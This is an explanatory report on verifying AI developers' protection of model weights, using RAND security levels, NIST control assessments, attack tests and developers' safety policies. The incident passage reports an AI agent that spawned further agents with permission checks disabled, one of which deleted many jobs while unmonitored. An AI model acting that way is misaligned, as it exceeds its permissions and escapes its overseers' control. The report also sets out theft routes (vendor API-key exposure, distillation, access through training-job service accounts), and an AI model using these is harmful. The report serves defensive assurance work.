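# Security assessments, attack tests and continuous monitoring as evidence that an AI developer protects its model weights

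## What outsiders need to know and the methods for finding out

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model consists of a fixed structure of calculations and a very long list of these numbers, which can run to terabytes. Most of the value of the money spent on training is in the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that made it. The companies that train the strongest models (called developers here) promise to protect the weights from theft. Regulators, customers, insurers, rival firms, foreign governments and the public all have a stake in whether they do, but these outsiders don't run the systems and mostly have to take the developer's word for it.

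US government computer security has two methods that might give outsiders more evidence. A control assessment checks whether an organization's safeguards, called controls, are in place and work. Controls can be anything from software to rules about who may enter a room. Continuous monitoring repeats these checks at set intervals, often automatically, and watches for new threats. Security teams also hire people to attack their systems. All three methods were developed for organizations that want to know about their own security, and it is far from clear how much they can help someone who suspects the organization of hiding something.

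### Why a theft is final

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to a report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), a US research organization. A competitor who wanted to reproduce either model without stealing it would need that computing power, plus the data and the developer's improvements to the algorithms. A thief who has the weights needs none of these, but does need computers to run the model, which RAND estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. These are 2024 prices, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one doesn't depend on the exact figures.

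Nobody can cancel a stolen model, because the copy runs on the thief's machines and copying it again costs almost nothing. The developer can no longer watch for misuse or close a user's account, and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training that the developer added before release. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

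Outsiders can't see for themselves whether a developer protects its model weights. The defenses sit on private networks and in guarded buildings, and developers have a reasonable excuse for saying little about them, since a full description would help an attacker. RAND accepts that security teams hold much information that they cannot responsibly share. It also argues that outsiders need to understand how a developer's measures translate into actual security, because a failure could cause harm far beyond the company.

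Theft of this kind is also hard to notice, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The developer may not know about a theft either, so its sincere belief that nobody has taken the weights is weaker evidence than it sounds, as is the absence of any publicly reported theft.

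### Three NIST documents and their intended reader

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes security guidelines for federal computer systems other than national security systems. Its base document, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), is a catalog of controls in 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. NIST issued a minor update in August 2025. Federal agencies must use the catalog, but it is voluntary for private companies. NIST intends each organization to select the controls that its own risks and obligations call for.

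SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022) is the companion guide for assessing whether the chosen controls work. NIST published the current version, Revision 5, in January 2022. Under this guide, a control is effective if it is correctly in place, operates as intended and produces the result the organization wanted.

SP 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), covers what happens after that first check. It defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support an organization's decisions about risk. The data always come in at discrete intervals, so "continuous" here means that the intervals are short enough for the decisions that depend on the data.

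All three documents serve much the same reader, the authorizing official. In a federal agency, this official decides whether a system may operate and, by approving it, accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. NIST names authorizing officials among the catalog's readers. Assessment results go to "organizational officials", according to the SP 800-53A summary that ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?* reprints. Dempsey and colleagues write that monitoring data help authorizing officials decide whether a system should keep its permission to run.

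An authorizing official can question the engineers, ask for the raw findings, request more tests and refuse authorization. With that check in place, it makes sense to let the organization decide how thorough the assessment should be. NIST's summary does this by leaving organizations to tailor the procedures at their discretion. The previous edition, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, told organizations to choose whatever would meet the aims of the assessment "in the most cost-effective manner" and with sufficient confidence. Under the catalog's assessment controls, *CA*, the authorizing official or a representative approves the assessment plan before the work begins. A developer with something to hide could use the same freedom to pick the easy checks.

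The documents can be useful to others too. NIST also lists auditors and Inspectors General (the watchdogs inside US agencies) among its readers, and it wants agencies to be able to accept one another's assessment evidence. An independent verifier, meaning a party that examines the developer on outsiders' behalf, could use the procedures as well. NIST (2024), a related guide for private organizations that hold sensitive federal information, provides for assessments by third parties or the government. It lets the customer, who is the party that needs convincing, define how deep the assessment goes and how much it covers. Outsiders would want something similar from an AI developer, but they would have to negotiate it because SP 800-53A doesn't give it to them.

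### Testing by attack

An assessor works through a list of safeguards. An attacker doesn't care about the list, which is the argument for testing by attack.

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into defined systems within agreed limits of time and method. The testers might get two weeks and the login servers in front of the machines that hold the weights, and at the end they would hand over a list of the holes they found. A red-team exercise is an authorized simulation of a particular adversary pursuing a goal. The team might play a criminal gang that has bribed an engineer, with the goal of getting a copy of the weights out of the data center by any route open to such a gang, including a phone call to the help desk. Such an exercise also tests whether the defenders notice, so it works best when most of them don't know it is coming. (AI companies also say "red-teaming" when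 they try to coax harmful answers out of a model. That is a different activity and tells outsiders very little about theft.)

When a developer announces that experts have tested its security, the tests may have covered only some of the possible attacks. RAND catalogs 38 methods of attack that could help a thief reach the weights, from password guessing to bribery to armed break-ins, and strong defenses against one kind do not make up for weak defenses against another. A penetration test can find the login servers secure without examining the help desk, and a red team can pursue one promising route and never look at the others.

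### RAND's Security Levels

Calling model weights "secure" means little without saying which attackers they are secure against. RAND addresses this with a scale of five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Attacker class |
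|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | OC1: hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | OC2: skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | OC3: famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | OC4: state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount over 100 times a year |
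| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer could truthfully claim SL2 and have little protection against its own staff.

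RAND defines each level by the attacker it stops, and gives each level a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would need. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lists for SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about each higher level. At the top, some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that shows it has every measure on the SL4 list therefore hasn't shown that those measures would stop an intelligence agency, and experts disagree about whether they would.

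As of May 2025, developers did not publish their security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on reaching SL5, made an informed guess at the time that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Outsiders had no way to check this guess.

### What makes evidence credible

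NIST says an assessment should provide assurance, which it explains as "grounds for confidence", an explanation that doesn't specify whose confidence. An official who already trusts the assessors needs fewer grounds than an outsider who trusts nobody involved.

Evidence is credible to an outsider if it is much more likely to be observed when the weights are well protected than when they are not, and if the developer would find it hard to stage. A year with no known theft hardly supports a developer's claim that its weights are well protected. One would expect such a year if the defenses were excellent, but also, roughly as much, if they were poor and nobody had tried to steal the weights, or if somebody had stolen them without leaving a trace. A written policy on access to the weights is weak evidence for the same reason, since careful and careless companies both have one.

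Suppose a skilled outside team gets an employee's laptop and six months to copy the weights, and fails. Weak defenses would probably not have held, so the result is some evidence that the defenses are strong, provided the developer didn't arrange it. The developer could have picked a mediocre team, put the likeliest routes off limits or told the security staff which week to watch. If it can produce a good result whatever the state of its defenses, that result is about as likely with weak defenses as with strong ones, and an outsider learns almost nothing from it. Comparing those two likelihoods already accounts for staging, but staging deserves separate mention because the developer usually controls the systems, the schedule and the budget, and so has many chances to do it.

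The strength of the evidence also depends on the attacker. If good commercial testers try for six months and fail to break in, that is respectable evidence that the developer can stop criminals, but weak evidence that it can stop a state with a stock of software flaws that no one else knows about.

Outsiders can find most kinds of weakness in evidence by asking four questions. A bad answer to any one of them can make the evidence worthless, even if the other three answers are good.

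1. Is it about the weights? A security certificate may cover the company's email and payroll and stop short of the machines that matter. Weights also turn up in more places than one might think. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that other organizations run on their own premises. Thiergart mentioned in 2025 that some weights still sat on researchers' laptops. One forgotten copy undoes the protection of all the rest.

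2. Who produced it? It makes a difference whether the findings come from the developer's own staff, from a firm that the developer pays and hopes to hire again, or from someone who answers to the outsiders. The name of the method won't settle this. When it released the draft of the current SP 800-53A, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the agency noted that the procedures suit self-assessments as well as independent ones. It is also worth asking who decided what to leave out.

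3. Could it have come out badly? If no plausible result would have counted as a failure, then passing means nothing. And if a failure was possible but the developer could have kept it private, outsiders are seeing only the tests that went well.

4. Is it still current? Permission to operate a federal system starts from evidence at one point in time, as Dempsey and colleagues observe, while the system and its surroundings go on changing. At an AI developer a new model, a new data center or a newly discovered software flaw can each make last year's findings obsolete. Thiergart's estimate is a fair example: it describes the labs of May 2025, and nobody should rely on it for the labs of December 2026.

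## Turning a security commitment into a claim that can be checked

Much of what AI developers publish about protecting their weights is too vague for evidence to confirm or refute. A developer that promises "strong security" can say it kept its promise whatever an assessor finds. So the verifier first has to establish what the developer has committed to, and may have to ask for a more specific commitment.

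### What developers promise

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, often revises its voluntary safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company promises to "maintain or improve on" a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package includes filters that block dangerous requests and "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures stay at least as robust. Outsiders have no scale for comparing the robustness of old and new measures, so they would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken this promise.

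The policy also mentions RAND's SL4, the level that should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need roughly that level once its models can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following it. Anthropic would follow something like this advice if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also match its competitors' safety measures if every competitor with such a model had strong ones. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

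Anthropic's plan for models that automate AI research includes "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched these projects. An outsider could check whether it had, but a company can run a research project for years without making its weights any safer.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had once committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be right, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

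Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 was supposed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, including attempts by criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use untargeted techniques. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3's scope, but this version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than from theft. Because the name ASL-3 stayed the same, a developer's promise to maintain it means little unless one knows which version the promise refers to.

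Anthropic now puts the details in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the second report, lists cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet stop those attackers and thinks no other leading developer can either. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic to keep to that description or report any noteworthy change. This duty is easier to check than most in the policy, though Anthropic could drop a safeguard in September and not tell outsiders until the following February.

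OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie security to what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls for security controls that meet a "High" standard once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes the standard through practices such as layered defenses, restricted access and regular third-party audits, but doesn't name a class of attacker that the controls must stop. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind matches dangerous capabilities to security levels on RAND's scale. This implies a class of attacker to stop for each capability, but DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations.

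| Promise | Attacker named | Standard named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: maintain or improve ASL-3 | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies (in the Risk Report) | Its own | Commitment, details may change |
| Anthropic: SL4 for the most dangerous models | The strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime | RAND's | Advice to the industry |
| Anthropic: moonshot security research | The world's best-resourced attackers | None | Plan to do research |
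| OpenAI (April 2025): "High" security controls | No class of attacker | Its own | Condition tied to capability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025): levels matched to capabilities | Implied by RAND's levels | RAND's | Recommendation |

Developers commit to security standards more often than to tests. OpenAI's audits are at least done by someone other than OpenAI, though an audit can mean many things. Anthropic's current policy includes red-teaming and bug bounties in ASL-3, but these are for finding jailbreaks and would reveal little about whether a thief could copy the weights.

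### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim must specify which weights it covers, which attackers they are safe from, on which systems, over what period and with what exceptions. A developer can easily leave any of these vague.

Product names don't reliably identify distinct sets of weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation and Fable 5 more widely, but according to ai.rud.is the two have identical weights and differ only in their filters, so a thief who stole the weights of one would also have the weights of the other. A developer may also hold copies saved partway through training, compressed copies, and versions trained further for a special purpose, any of which could be worth stealing. Some models are never released. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic is keeping for its own use. A security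 claim about "our released models" would exclude such internal models, whose weights may be the developer's most valuable.

Besides a label such as "corporate espionage team", the claim has to state the attacker's resources and starting access. A spy at the cloud company that hosts the model may already have physical access to the machine, while a spy at a rival company has to break in from outside. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose computers it uses.

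Anthropic's 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider, though, was based on having access to systems that process weights, or being able to request it. On one reading, a technician at the cloud company is therefore one of the insiders that ASL-3 doesn't cover. On another, the technician is an ordinary attacker whom ASL-3 should stop, because they have no permission to read the weights. People defended both readings in the discussion of the post, and an assessor would have had to choose one before starting.

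The systems are all the places where the weights are stored or run, and a developer has to know what they are before it can claim anything about them. Problems are most often hidden in this part of the claim.

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's position on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so the description can be about seven months old by then. In the August report, Anthropic gives reasons to expect protection to weaken in the meantime: new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers with uneven security, models improve faster than defenses do, and tighter limits on legitimate use make theft relatively more attractive.

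Exceptions can make a claim meaningless. The same report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outbound traffic, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and a rule that computers run only approved programs. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. Some secrecy is reasonable, but "two people must approve access" might have an exception for emergencies, or one for every automated process in the company, and the public can't tell which.

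### A worked example

Take Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with the list of attackers from the August report. The following version is an illustration and isn't Anthropic's wording:

> From July 15, 2026 to January 15, 2027, a team of ten professional criminals or corporate spies with several months and $1 million could not have obtained a usable copy of the weights of Mythos 5, Fable 5 or Model 2. This claim covers every machine that stored or ran those weights, whoever owned it, and includes attackers employed by the machine's owner. It does not cover people Anthropic had authorized to read the weights, or states using previously unknown chains of flaws. An attached list gives all other exceptions.

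The August report's coverage date is July 15. The team's size and budget are those RAND uses for OC3, its class for criminal syndicates and industrial spies. These figures replace the phrase "highly protected", for which no test exists, with a level of effort that a hired team could imitate.

Evidence cannot prove this claim, but several findings would refute it. A test team working within those limits might get the weights out, or an assessor might find a copy on an unlisted machine with weaker protection than the rest. An engineer might turn out to have been skipping the two-person approval under an exception missing from the attached list. That would show that the claim was inaccurate, though not that a criminal could have stolen the weights.

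The rewritten claim also counts the cloud company's technician as an attacker, so the developer has to decide whether its commitment covers that person. Anthropic might object that it never promised that much. If it then narrowed the wording, outsiders would at least know that they were relying on Google's or Amazon's staff.

The claim doesn't amount to SL3, although the names ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article on the security of internal models, puts the leading AI companies at broadly SL3, the level meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, so fully meeting ASL-3 would not by itself meet SL3.

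### How the boundary can hide the problem

An assessment covers a chosen set of machines, people and services. Security professionals call the limit of this set the system boundary. If the developer chooses the boundary, every finding within it can be accurate even if the weights leak by a route outside it.

Suppose the developer's claim covers only the storage where it keeps its master copies. Storage is fairly easy to defend, because the files can stay encrypted and few people need them. But the model runs on inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, and these need the weights unencrypted while they compute. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of the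 threats they design against. The claim about storage can therefore be true without covering the copies on inference servers, which are the most exposed.

Researchers also need copies of the weights, because training a model further or studying its inner workings takes direct access to them. Researchers like to write code and try it immediately. For the highest level of security, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding wherever the weights are and allow only code that someone has tested and signed. Most research is done very differently, so developers have a motive to leave research machines outside the boundary.

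Internal use can escape attention because no customer sees it. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover all its publicly deployed models, but they must cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic determines that it adds significantly to certain risks. The August report also describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the agents, and it discovered the incident because the jobs were missing. As far as the published account goes, nobody took any weights. But a boundary that listed only people and their accounts would have omitted the agents, which could act on the same machines.

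Contractors' access is another gap. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, an advanced model released only to selected users. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached any weights or customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same incident, in which an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release.

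The intruders had access to the model but not its weights. They could send it requests and read the answers only until Anthropic cut them off, which wouldn't have stopped someone with a copy of the weights. The incident therefore wasn't a theft of the weights, and it doesn't refute a claim that criminals can't steal them.

It is still relevant, because someone with enough access can train another model on the answers, a method called distillation, and get some of the original's abilities without touching its weights. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement in abilities that Anthropic considers high-risk. The route also matters, because the contractors came in through a vendor's systems and not through the service that customers use. A claim that covered only that service would have stayed true throughout. An assessor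 should ask whether any vendor's systems have a similar path to the weights.

The August report describes a larger failure of the same sort. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people rate answers. ai.rud.is adds that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved transcripts and found no sign of worrying misuse. These filters screened a model's answers and did not guard its weights, but the company had been telling the public about safeguards that did not cover a very large group of users. It apparently took eleven months to notice, so an outsider shouldn't assume that a developer knows which users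 and systems its own safeguards cover.

### From the claim to the controls

NIST's catalog has far more controls than anyone could usefully check for one claim, so the verifier uses the claim to choose among them. The verifier traces the routes by which the attacker named in the claim could reach the weights it covers, finds a step on each route that the developer can block, and picks the controls that block it.

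An attacker who has taken over an inference server still has to move the weights out, which takes time because they are large. If the weights fill one terabyte and the connection carries one megabyte per second, the transfer takes just under 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than three years. A cap on outbound traffic, built into the hardware so that an intruder can't lift it with software, can therefore stop this theft even if nobody notices the intruder. An attacker who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only about ten months at the lower speed, so the right cap depends on which weights, attacker and period the claim covers.

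Preventing a bribed engineer from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out requires other controls, such as two-person approval and searches at the door. If the claim excludes authorized insiders, as the example above does, these controls matter less to the verdict, and the assessor can spend the time elsewhere.

The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has made this kind of selection for the hardest case. Its first draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, is designed for an attack by a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, which means it picks controls from the catalog, fills in some of the values NIST leaves blank and adds guidance for a particular use. It has 43 controls from 10 of the catalog's 20 families.

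Under the draft, the developer keeps the weights in "enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave sits in a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. At least two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. This blocks theft over the network, but whoever carries the disks could steal the data, so the draft also has rules on vetting staff and guarding the rooms. The building rules come from US intelligence standards for rooms that hold secret information. Which of them apply depends on whether the developer claims to protect only against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

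A developer could meet much of this and still have proved little, because the draft leaves important values open. The control against smuggling data out, SC-7(10), requires "exfiltration tests", in which someone tries to get data past the defenses. Thiergart and colleagues don't set how often these tests must be run, so under the draft's rules the developer decides. They also list the speed limit as an open question. An assessor who reports that a developer has met SC-7(10) should therefore give the speed limit, the size of the model and the date of the last test. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether stealing the weights under that limit would take two weeks or three years.

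The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (SL5 Task Force, 2026) includes no controls from the catalog's family for assessment, authorization and monitoring, which covers planning assessments, hiring independent assessors and monitoring continuously. The web copy, updated on June 4, still has 43 controls in 10 families. This first version covers only what developers must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so the omission doesn't mean the task force sees no need for outside checks. The full standard will build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 and other existing government requirements. Other control families in the draft already include some testing. For example, developers must test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. But the draft doesn't yet explain how anyone would verify SL5.

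The draft's proposal for who approves a building is more troubling. The government standards behind the building rules rely on government accreditation, but Thiergart and colleagues give the job to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. They list as an unresolved question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with accreditation by the government. Self-certification gives an outsider rather little assurance, because a security chief who refuses to approve a building may delay the company's next model, and answers to the people who want that model finished.

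NIST has also been planning overlays for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The paper contained no finished overlay. The one for developers would be the most relevant to protecting weights. Because it would draw on SP 800-53, an assessor could check its controls with the procedures NIST already publishes in SP 800-53A.

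## Assessing controls with NIST SP 800-53A

After choosing controls that should stop a thief, the verifier can use the procedures in SP 800-53A to find out whether the controls work. NIST (2025) updated the current version, Revision 5, alongside the control catalog. NIST withdrew Revision 4 in January 2023, so an assessor who still cites it is using outdated procedures.

The control AC-6, least privilege, illustrates the procedure. It requires an organization to give people and programs only the access they need for their work. For model weights, read access matters most, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. Suppose a developer has 3,000 accounts on the systems that hold its weights, and its policy allows 40 of them to read the weights.

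### Choosing the controls

An assessor starts with the security plan, in which the organization lists a system's controls and explains how it carries them out. *800-53a*, a set of online notes on Revision 5, gives the planning steps in order. The assessor decides which of the plan's controls to assess, selects the matching procedures and adapts them to the system. The assessor then adds procedures for any requirements the catalog doesn't cover, combines overlapping work to save money and submits the assessment plan for approval.

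If the developer left a control out of its security plan, an assessor who works only from that plan won't notice. The verifier can reduce this risk by comparing the plan with the routes an attacker could take to the weights.

A developer that rents computers from a cloud company also relies on the company's guards, locks and basic software. NIST calls safeguards that several systems share "common controls". According to *800-53a*, the assessor of one system confirms that the system uses them but doesn't assess them again, because someone else has assessed them separately. But that separate assessment may have been about ordinary business data, and may not have covered theft by the cloud company's own technicians. If the developer claims that its weights are protected from those technicians, the assessor needs to read the cloud company's assessment to find out whether and how it covered them.

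### Splitting the control into determination statements

SP 800-53A divides each control into determination statements, the smallest parts that an assessor can judge separately. In Revision 4, NIST split the controls more finely so that organizations could target particular weaknesses and automate more of the work.

The 2024 NIST guide for private organizations that hold sensitive federal information has a procedure for least privilege derived from SP 800-53A. In this guide, Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, combine AC-6 with some closely related controls and arrive at eight determination statements. Adapted to model weights, they would read roughly as follows:

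1. The developer has defined which security functions need authorization, such as changing who can read the weights.
2. It has defined which security information needs authorization, such as encryption keys.
3. It has defined how often it will review people's access.
4. Every person and program that can read the weights needs to do so for its work.
5. Someone has authorized all access to the listed security functions.
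6. Someone has authorized all access to the listed security information.
7. The developer reviews access as often as it said it would.
8. It removes or changes access when necessary.

Statements 1 to 3 require only that the developer has chosen something. If it writes down "every five years" as the interval between reviews and then holds them that often, it meets both the statement about defining an interval and the one about carrying out reviews. Between reviews, many of the people with access may move to jobs that don't require it. NIST calls these choices organization-defined parameters, and an outsider who doesn't know what the developer chose can't interpret the assessment's result.

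The statement about who can read the weights (4) matters most for theft, and it covers programs as well as people. NIST's discussion of AC-6, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, extends least privilege to system processes, which should have no more access than their purpose requires. At an AI developer, training jobs, backup software and inference servers all read weights without a person opening a file, and AI agents may too. An assessor who asks only which employees have access will miss most of the ways the weights are read.

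### Examining, interviewing and testing

The assessor can use three methods to judge a statement. Examining means reading, inspecting or observing something. Interviewing means discussing it with the people involved. Testing means operating a safeguard under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen.

For least privilege, NIST SP 800-53A lists items an assessor might examine, including the access policy, the list of users' permissions, the system's settings and logs, and records of past reviews and revoked access. For the weights, the assessor would want the names of all 40 approved accounts, the reason for each approval, and the logs of who read the files. If ten of the 40 accounts haven't been used to read the weights in a year, they probably don't need access.

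The people to interview are the security staff, the system administrators and those who decide on access. Practical questions tend to be more useful than general ones. An administrator will say yes if asked whether the company follows least privilege, but may reveal more if asked what happens when a training run fails at three in the morning and the engineer on duty isn't among the approved 40. If the answer is a shared emergency password, the assessor has found a route to the weights that may not be documented.

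The assessor could test the control by logging in as an ordinary researcher and trying to open the weights, which the system should refuse. The assessor could also withdraw someone's permission and measure how long that person can still read the files.

These methods can produce opposite findings about the same statement. Suppose the developer shows an assessor its policy, signed approvals for all 40 accounts and the minutes of its last four access reviews, and an administrator confirms that nobody else can read the weights. The assessor reasonably concludes that only people who need access have it, and records the statement as satisfied.

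A second assessor asks for an ordinary researcher's account and cannot open the weights with it. The assessor then submits a training job. Training requires the weights, so the job runs under a service account (an account for programs) that is one of the approved 40. The job copies part of the weights into the researcher's folder. If 600 researchers can submit jobs, all 600 can read the weights, and the correct finding is "other than satisfied".

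The first assessor received accurate information. The developer had approved 40 accounts, and 40 accounts had direct permission. But 600 researchers had access that nobody had decided to give them, and the documents didn't show this because they recorded only the developer's decisions.

Examining a control can involve more than reading policies. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which introduces a set of worked examples for older revisions, distinguishes reading documents from looking directly at a mechanism or watching people carry out a process. An assessor who examined the settings of the program that runs training jobs might have found the same hole without testing anything, while one who tested only by trying to open the file would have missed it. The report should therefore tell outsiders what the assessor looked at or tried, as well as whether the control was "examined" or "tested".

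FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, has become stricter about this. It now requires independent assessors to review the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) says they shouldn't "simply review documentation or screenshots". FedRAMP also separates evidence that a measure is in place from evidence that it works. For a firewall, the company shows that the blocking rules exist and then that they block traffic. Similarly, an AI developer would show the access list for its weights and then show that attempts to read them by anyone not on it fail, including attempts through a training job.

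### Depth and coverage

An assessor also has to decide how closely to look and how much to look at. SP 800-53A calls these depth and coverage, and each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. The descriptions in this table come from NIST's worked examples for the older revisions, but Revision 5 keeps the same three names.

| Setting | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A high-level look for required content and obvious errors | A representative sample |
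| Focused | A closer study, with active investigation of how things work | The basic sample plus specific items that matter most |
| Comprehensive | A thorough and detailed analysis | A larger sample, described as "sufficiently large" |

At the basic level, an assessor checking the 3,000 accounts might skim the access policy and compare a few dozen accounts with the approved list. A focused assessment would also cover the administrators and the service accounts, and trace how a training job gets its permissions. A comprehensive assessment would also examine the design of the storage system and the code that grants access. For comprehensive testing, *800-53a* calls for detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure, including material such as source code, so a developer that won't show the assessor its code can't get a comprehensive test of the software that protects its weights.

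The two settings help an assessor find different faults. An assessor could study five accounts in detail or glance at all 3,000. The hole in the training system affects hundreds of people in the same way, so a close look at any one of their accounts could reveal it. A forgotten account belonging to someone who left last year is easy to recognize, but only if the assessor checks it.

The labels for coverage are vague. NIST doesn't specify how many accounts make a sample "sufficiently large", so one assessor might call a check of 60 accounts comprehensive while another checks 2,000 for the same label.

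### What a sample of accounts can show

Suppose the assessor picks 60 of the 3,000 accounts at random, checks each one carefully and finds no fault. If 5% of all the accounts were faulty, each pick would have a 95% chance of being good, and the chance of all 60 being good would be about 4.6% (0.95^60). The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the accounts are faulty, which could still be roughly 150 accounts.

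If the sample contains no faults, a quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the sample size. A sample of 60 accounts gives a limit of 5%, and a sample of 300 gives 1%, or about 30 faulty accounts in total. The "95% confidence" means that if more accounts than the limit were faulty, a sample would contain no faults less than one time in 20.

A thief may need only one account that can read the weights, and random samples are very bad at finding a single account. An error rate below 5% is good enough for many other purposes, such as controlling access to a holiday calendar, where it matters little if 150 employees have access they shouldn't.

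| Faulty accounts among 3,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 96% | 58 |
| 30 | 46% | 284 |
| 10 | 18% | 776 |
| 1 | 2% | 2,850 |

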